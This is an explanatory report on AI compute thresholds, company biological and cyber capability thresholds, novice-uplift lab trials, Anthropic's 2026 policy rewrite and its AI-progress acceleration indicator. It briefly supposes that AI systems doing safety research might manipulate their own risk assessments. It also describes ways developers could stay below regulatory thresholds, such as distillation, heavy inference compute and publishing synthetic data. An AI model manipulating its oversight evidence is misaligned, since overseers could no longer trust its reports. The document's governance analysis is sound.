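A model can also use more computing power when it answers a question, by writing out long chains of reasoning or by producing many answers and selecting the best. This is called *inference* compute. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of inference governance, reviews the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that all of them count only training compute. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single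 pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. If that hundredfold difference is roughly right, a model could have the capability and still fall below both the European and the American thresholds. Whoever runs the model also decides how much inference compute it uses, and can increase it long after the developer has filed its notification.

*Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways developers could reach comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. The New York legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million to train.

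### Whether the number should go up or down

All of this suggests lowering the thresholds, but the European experts recommend raising theirs. The disagreement is about what the thresholds should detect. A threshold meant to detect a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to detect the most advanced models of the day has to rise with the size of the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

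Suppose that 10^25 operations marked the most advanced models at the start, and that for three years the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold annually while training efficiency improves threefold annually. The largest runs would then use between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 operations, while matching the original capability would take only 3.7 × 10^23. A threshold for the most advanced models would have to be at least 1,700 times higher than a threshold for the original capability, and 10^25 would be wrong for both.

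The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. By this definition, an old threshold errs mainly by flagging models that are no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals across those dates range from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommend a threshold of 10^26, which should flag few enough models for regulators to examine each one properly, ideally the 10 to 20 most advanced.

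However, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear, unless society has found some defence in the meantime. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread to cheaper models, and would leave those models mainly to other laws.

Lowering the threshold to follow a fixed capability has a serious drawback, because a threshold low enough to catch the most efficient dangerous model would also catch many harmless ones, including older models whose developers lacked the better algorithms. For example, the Commission's guidelines include a model with 1.7 billion parameters that took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train, which is the figure that the threefold estimate gives after three years. Nobody would rank it with the leading models of 2023, since its developer used the compute to make a small model as good as possible, not to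 match a large one.

### What belongs in the count

Training compute is easy to count only after someone has defined training. The act includes all computation meant to enhance the model's capabilities before release. The European Commission had to turn this definition into rules for particular techniques, and some of the results are odd.

The compute used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training data produced by an AI model, usually counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to include the compute for all 100. But if the data are publicly accessible, the compute that produced them does not count, because nobody could reliably tell them from other public data. A developer could therefore in principle reduce its total by publishing a dataset. When a developer distills a large model into a small one, it leaves out the compute that trained the large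 model, which may be most of the compute behind the small model's ability. Compute for failed experiments and for research that leads to more efficient methods is also exempt, since this work improves the model only through what people learn from it.

It is similarly unclear how to count compute for combined models. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 operations, the total could be counted as 10^26, or as 10^25 on the view that merging mostly pools existing abilities. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, but admit that a developer could then hide compute by combining several large models. The Commission chose to include the compute that trained the combined weights. The same model can therefore be above or below a threshold depending on the counting rule, even when the arithmetic is correct.

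A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25, the same threshold above which the act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25.

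The European Commission has a sensible reason for using a relative limit, since training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. But fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Almost no fine-tuning will ever reach the one-third limit, even if it adds a dangerous skill or removes a safeguard. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the rule forward-looking.

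### Hooker's objection and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds likely to fail. Small models regularly outperform larger predecessors, and much of the improvement comes from data quality, fine-tuning and inference, which a count of training operations captures poorly or not at all.

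Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that developers may focus on staying below the threshold instead of reducing risk. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but this objection does not depend on who makes it. The paper also argued that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the European one almost fourfold in 2024.

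Lennart Heim, one of the experts behind the European study, had already defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler that has the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for choosing which models deserve oversight and further scrutiny, because regulators can obtain it early, quantify it and have outsiders verify it. They do not claim that it measures risk accurately, and they would use it only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend.

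Using the threshold as a filter answers much of Hooker's criticism. A false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing, so the threshold can be low and imprecise. The GPT-5 case is also a weaker objection than it seems. A threshold just below the largest training runs could have missed GPT-5, but a filter at 10^25 operations would have caught both models, since GPT-5 very probably used more than that.

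The defence is much weaker against missed triggers, because nobody examines a model that falls below the threshold, so later capability tests cannot correct the error. Inference compute, distillation and better algorithms all produce such errors. Erben and colleagues recognise that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that uses little compute, but they saw no sign of this in the data to 2024. GPT-5 appears to be a partial move in that direction. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if it learns about a dangerous one in some other way.

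The defence of the threshold as a filter also fits the AI Act imperfectly. A pure filter would only trigger an examination of the model, but crossing 10^25 FLOP also immediately imposes duties to reduce risk and secure the model. This partly explains why the threshold's exact position matters so much to companies.

### Updating, supplementing or replacing the number

The least disruptive remedy is to update the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues propose a review twice a year, because the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months. California's law requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would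 keep up with the most advanced models without a political decision. But companies could not be sure which rules would apply to a model they were planning, and a leading laboratory could move everyone's threshold by choosing what to disclose. The threshold would also rise even as efficient models below it became more capable.

Another approach is to measure more than training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of logarithms,

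*M* = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(inference compute),

so that a model with modest training but heavy inference could still score highly. The weights *a* and *b* would have to come from data on how far each kind of compute can replace the other, and they would drift as methods improved. The regulator would also need to know how much inference compute customers will use, which the developer cannot know before release.

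Capability tests would come closer to measuring the target condition. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold, and Article 51 lets the Commission add them. Tests could also help check reported compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Its developer may have left out a training run, or may just have used a better algorithm, in which case the comparison shows how far the threshold has drifted. But tests require a trained model, so they cannot replace the early notice that made compute attractive. Company safety frameworks already rely on capability tests, which have their own measurement problems.

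Lawmakers could also base the trigger on the size of the company instead of the individual model. Revenue and research spending appear in audited accounts, and neither depends on how a developer divides its computation between training and inference. A company above the limit would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, including distilled models and systems it uses only internally. California's $500 million test is a step in this direction, but it applies only to developers that have also passed 10^26 operations. However, a small firm that builds a powerful model cheaply would escape a size-based rule, and such firms become more likely as the cost of capability falls.

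## Biological and cyber capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Most companies define their biological and cyber thresholds by the kind of harm a model would make possible. Deciding from test scores whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards without knowing whether a model had crossed it.

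### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can substitute for the rare specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. For this second scenario, the policy assumes that there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world and that the team has millions of dollars, and it compares the result with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These figures illustrate the danger but don't specify a test score that would mark the threshold.

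OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains its two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. In biology, High means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means the model removes a bottleneck for attackers, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with Critical cyber capability could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

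Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and also defines them by the harm a model could enable. Its February 2025 framework included a number in one cyber level, which a model would reach by cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by at least 90%. This number still describes the target condition, because nobody can observe what such attacks cost with and without the model.

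Testers can observe a different kind of number. A *test cut-off* is a score, often the average of human experts, above which the company takes a result seriously. An *uplift ratio* compares people who have the model with people who do not. If 30% of the first group complete a task and 15% of the second group do, the uplift is 2. An *alert threshold* is a cut-off the developer sets below the dangerous level as a buffer. In 2025 Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the company's cyber capability levels, but not the level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

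### From a virology score to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it finished testing in April 2026, shows how one score fed into a decision. The score is from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology, many of them with images. Human experts averaged 0.221, which Anthropic uses as its cut-off, and Mythos Preview scored 0.574.

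The test is one of several that bear on the known-weapons threshold. In two longer tasks, the model had to work through acquiring a virus from start to finish, and it scored 0.81 and 0.94 against a cut-off of 0.80. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median rating was 2, equal to the cut-off. But the model could not reliably design DNA that would both work and pass gene-synthesis companies' screening for dangerous orders. In a trial where biologists used the model to write a laboratory protocol, the protocols contained far more errors than the cut-off allows.

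The model passed some of the cut-offs and failed others, and Anthropic has no published rule for combining them. Its specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides. On known weapons, Anthropic concluded that it is hard to be confident either way. It still applied its safeguards, which are classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous content) and a vetting process for users who need an exemption.

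The model fairly clearly fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. A rating of 4 for the model's help from at least a third of the expert panel would have been a meaningful signal, but no expert rated it that high. On a biological sequence design task, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists but did not beat the best of them.

However, Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models crossed the novel-weapons threshold on "a very literal reading" of its wording at the time. The threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, which any tool that makes scientists more productive can do. Anthropic instead judged the model by what it had meant the threshold to detect. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so seven weeks later in version 3.3 of the policy. The new wording is better, because a threshold that every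 useful model crosses cannot identify the dangerous ones. But Anthropic decided what the threshold had meant after seeing the results for its own model. A number fixed in advance would have prevented this, though a badly chosen number could have forced the wrong decision.

No threshold triggered the most drastic measure in the case, Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic made that decision because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The policy has no cyber threshold, and Williams and Freund point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed even its earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been keeping under assessment.

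### A better model with a worse score

The protocol trial shows how unstable a single indicator can be. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons work to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The cut-off was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol, so lower scores mean a more capable model.

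| Model that participants used | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 performed worse than the model it replaced, although it did notably better on the sequence-design task. The conditions differed slightly. Everyone had 16 working hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the other two groups over three. The groups were also small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.9, so a gap of 1.0 between two equally good models would not be unusual.

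None of this affected a decision, because all three averages were far from 1.8. With a cut-off of 6, Opus 4.5 would have set off the trigger but its successor would not have, so a company that followed the number strictly could have withdrawn its safeguards from the newer model. A larger trial would reduce the noise, but each participant must be a trained biologist who is available for two working days.

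### Tests that stop being informative

Automated tests are easy to repeat and much less noisy, but they become uninformative once models score near the maximum. Anthropic excluded every biological test that Opus 4.5 had saturated from the Mythos Preview assessment. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests across all risk areas. The remaining evidence includes expert opinion and reports from staff who use the model, which Anthropic describes as subjective and not necessarily reliable.

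A test can stop being useful as a trigger before models saturate it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 on the Virology Capabilities Test and Mythos Preview scored 0.574, so the test still separates strong models. But both scores are more than twice the cut-off of 0.221, so it cannot serve as a rule-out test for either model.

By contrast, two models scored on either side of the 0.80 cut-off on the first of the long virology tasks, Opus 4.6 at 0.79 and Mythos Preview at 0.81. It would be hard to argue that a difference of 0.02 separates a model that needs safeguards from one that doesn't. Anthropic treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

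Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the February rewrite of the policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. The company's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Establishing that would require finding out what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

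### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

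The models had already outscored experts on the usual tests. OpenAI's o3, which was available throughout the trial, had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the human virologists' average. Yet only 4 of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when to distrust the reply. In the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants who used the models requested the right materials no more often than the control group. Some of the necessary skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than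 any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. People with AI access had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without access, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with access also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It estimates the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

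That interval is compatible with both a true uplift of 2 on these laboratory tasks and no uplift at all, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use uplift as a trigger. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rates they observed, the eight-week trial of 153 people had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

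The trial was also slow. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had released several newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst case, since later models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Anthropic, which supported the trial, concludes more generally that such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Quick tests cover current models but provide little evidence about real laboratories, and by the time a laboratory trial provides that evidence, people have largely stopped using the models it tested.

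Some researchers are trying a cheaper design between the two. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on biology benchmarks and computer-based tasks. This design can show whether novices can get the knowledge out of a model, which was one of the problems in the laboratory, but not whether they could keep a cell culture alive.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule the danger out

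Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards once tests can no longer show that a model is below the capability threshold, rather than waiting for tests to show that it has crossed it. In practice, the cut-off of the rule-out test becomes the threshold that triggers safeguards. Because this trigger is lower, the companies accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer models that have crossed the capability threshold.

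Claude Opus 4 was the first of these cases, in May 2025. Anthropic had ruled out the relevant biological capability for all its earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, but it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic activated the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in its policy, which included classifiers for biological and chemical weapons content, access controls, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model. In February 2026 it still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous.

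OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High anyway, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and had automated monitors check its biology-related conversations.

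OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in that area as a precaution, because OpenAI had no firm proof that the model could automate a whole attack but could not rule it out. OpenAI added automated monitoring and a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to the more advanced capabilities. False alarms are a particular problem here. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the person who has to repair it, so a safeguard that stops attackers also hinders defenders.

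Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before from expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Two days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers was to have the full cyber capabilities.

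The precaution for Opus 4 has lasted more than a year, and nobody has found out whether it was necessary. The uncertainty about Astra ended after 25 days, and OpenAI later judged that the alarm was correct. If the company had waited for proof, the stricter controls on internal work would not have started until September. OpenAI also had to decide quickly how to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, had complained that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A trigger with no specified safety measure can still raise an alarm, but the developer must then choose a response under time pressure and with a product waiting.

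The burden of precaution also grows over time. Once models score too high for a test to rule out a dangerous capability, the test cannot rule it out for later models either, and the safeguard becomes permanent unless someone develops a harder test. That is tolerable when the safeguard is a classifier that most users never notice. Anthropic found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Its policy would have required much more at higher levels, probably including protection against theft by states. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A developer that is unsure about a model can add a filter, but it is far less likely to stop work for years.

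### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk at an acceptable level. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

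The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It now recommends stronger measures, such as security against state attackers, to all developers, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals.

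The *Risk Report*, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months, is the main replacement for the old system. Each report describes what the company's models can do, who might misuse them and how, and which safeguards are in place. It also estimates the remaining risk and explains why the company believes the benefits justify it. Anthropic still has to state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but less depends on the answer, and the company may examine the question in less detail if the safeguards are already running.

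Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, politics in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and the requirements at the higher levels looked impossible for one company to meet. Its underlying argument is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

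Only the first reason is about measurement, and it doesn't justify removing the consequence of a bad result. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to report the evidence in full instead of forcing it into a yes or a no, but Anthropic could have done that and still kept its promise to pause, by tying the promise to the overall judgement in the Risk Report. The reason against doing so was the disadvantage of acting alone.

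Williams and Freund, in an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern is that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a report defending a release despite finding the risk too high would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

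But they also note that the old promise was weaker than it looked. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and they had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and for explaining its decisions to proceed in a more structured way than any other leading developer does.

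Critics of the rewrite find this too generous. For many of them, the "then" was the whole point of an if-then commitment, and some had trusted Anthropic more than its competitors because of that commitment. They argue that if a company can delete a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise never bound the company. They don't consider a Risk Report a substitute, because Anthropic can publish an alarming one and continue as before.

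The critics are right that the new policy weakens the trigger. A certain finding was supposed to stop development under the old policy, but even the worst finding now mostly requires Anthropic to explain more and obtain more approvals. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and proceeds partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must describe how it compares with those competitors and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members, must then approve the report.

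Anthropic kept one promise to delay development and deployment. It applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors and its model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this promise, however dangerous the result, and the promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

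## Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic still promises to delay AI development in two situations, and both depend on a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is meant to identify the early stage of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. It includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic first published an indicator of that pace, which suggested that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. The company decided that its model had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the speed-up to people, not AI systems.

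### What the policy counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

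The second case applies only if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Finally, further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

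A doubling means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Yearly gains multiply, so a doubling would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the number of researchers would achieve far less, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns and every promising idea still needs compute to test it.

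Crossing the threshold has several consequences besides Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is well ahead of its competitors. Williams and Freund explain that the company commits to pursue the relevant goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These goals include researching protection against the best-resourced attackers and keeping central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour. A risk report on such a model needs a full external review if its redactions keep readers from judging the risk. If Anthropic had strong evidence that all competitors with similar models could show that they had contained the catastrophic risk, it would also delay development until its own protections were as good as theirs.

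Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are strictest at this threshold, partly because the evidence about risk may become unreliable. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate it.

### Two changes of wording

The February 2026 policy described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that this could mean either a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. It chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April.

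Five days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey in which its technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them than they would be without AI. The average estimate was about fourfold. If those estimates were right and the threshold had meant productivity, Mythos Preview would have crossed it easily. But the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic estimated the model had less than doubled.

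Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so Anthropic was already familiar with the model when it changed the wording. The timing does not show that the results influenced the change, and a doubling of "AI progress" more naturally refers to capabilities. But Anthropic decided what the threshold meant only after it had a model for which the answer mattered, as it later did with its threshold for novel biological weapons.

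In the same system card, Anthropic explained that it wants to detect *AI-attributable acceleration*, the part of a speed-up that AI systems cause by doing the research. A company's total pace of progress also depends on its headcount, tools and compute. In the ninefold example, a developer that increased its compute 27-fold in one year instead of threefold, with the usual threefold gain in algorithms, would reach the 81-fold gain without any help from AI, and a trigger based on total pace would fire. The same kind of confounding set off the Sahm rule in July 2024.

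Anthropic still considers the total pace of progress useful for ruling out acceleration by AI. The company argues that if progress as a whole has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it. This test is unreliable if something else is slowing progress at the same time, a case that version 3.4 addresses.

Suppose the AI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on some scale. Then the easy ideas run out, and researchers without AI could manage only 7 points a year, but AI tools bring the pace back to 14. The measured rate has not changed, even though AI has doubled the pace people could have achieved alone. Under version 3.4 this does not cross the threshold, because the pace would have to be double the best earlier rate, or 28 points a year.

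Anthropic's reason is that such a balance could well persist, so one would expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth, but it means that a flat trend can no longer rule out AI-attributable acceleration. The balance also might not last. If a large supply of new chips eased the shortage slowing progress, AI systems already responsible for half of that progress could make the trend steepen quickly. This is not far-fetched. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated a conclusion from its August risk report that internal use of recent AI models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

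The second baseline also depends on correctly separating AI's contribution from that of human researchers. If human researchers raised the pace from 14 to 20 points a year for three generations of models, a doubling would from then on require 40 points a year instead of 28. If AI had caused much of that rise but the company had credited its staff, the AI speedup it was trying to detect would have raised the threshold for detecting it.

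In the changelog to version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the policy, it suggests that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding consequences may be sensible.

### How the AECI turns test scores into a trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic maintains its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). When Anthropic introduced it in April, the data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. The two indexes use different mixes of benchmarks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

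The calculation uses *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. In a common form of the method, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

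where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that together best reproduce all the known scores. Many scores can be missing, because a model's capability can be estimated from any subset of the benchmarks, though with fewer results the estimate is less certain.

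Anthropic estimates all the values together and recalculates them whenever it updates the data. A new model that does unexpectedly badly on an old benchmark can make that benchmark look harder, which raises the capability estimates of earlier models that did well on it. This re-estimation changes past values even though nobody has tested the old models again.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not advance the company's frontier. It plots the remaining scores against time, picks one of the models as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it. The *slope ratio* is

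*R* = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line.

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means the AECI is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic repeats the calculation using each of the three models before the latest one as the breakpoint.

A slope ratio of 2 matches the policy's doubling only if a point on the AECI represents the same amount of progress at every level. That is hardest to check at the top of the scale, where Anthropic has few benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, and easy benchmarks give imprecise estimates of a strong model's capability. With *a* = 0.1, for example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and about 95% on one of difficulty 120. An error of one percentage point changes the model's estimated capability by 0.4 points on the harder benchmark and by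 2.2 points on the easier one.

### What the ratio showed for Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Defensible breakpoints therefore put the acceleration anywhere from just below a doubling to more than twice the threshold. Anthropic tested the calculation by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also reran the analysis for earlier release dates, using only the data available at each date, to check whether every model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. It concluded that the curve had bent upwards but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. Its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

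A wide range is to be expected when one new model is far above the old trend. Suppose the frontier had been rising by *s* points a year, and the newest model is *J* points above that trend. If the later line simply runs from the breakpoint to the newest model, and *T* is the time between them in years, the slope ratio is

*R* = 1 + *J* / (*s* × *T*).

With an earlier slope of 13.6 points a year and a jump of 5 points above the earlier trend, a breakpoint two months before the newest model gives a ratio of later to earlier slope of 3.2. A breakpoint six months before it gives 1.7, because the same jump is spread over a longer period. With real data the later line also passes near the models in between, but it is equally sensitive to the last point. Estimates of a trend at the end of a data series are generally unreliable, and banking supervisors have the same difficulty with credit data.

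The ratio is also the same whether the 5 points are real progress or measurement error. An error of that size is quite possible given the AECI's published intervals, and with a six-month segment it would raise or lower the ratio by about 0.7. If a company automatically paused development at a ratio of 2, the decision would depend largely on one uncertain score and on where an analyst had placed the breakpoint.

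### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated. It gave four reasons for concluding that this was not an AI-attributable doubling.

The first is that human researchers had made the advances behind the gains Anthropic could identify. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. If true, this settles most of the question. But the company notes that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the research is sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more detail. The interviews also cover only identified gains, and researchers may not notice how much many small uses of AI have helped them overall.

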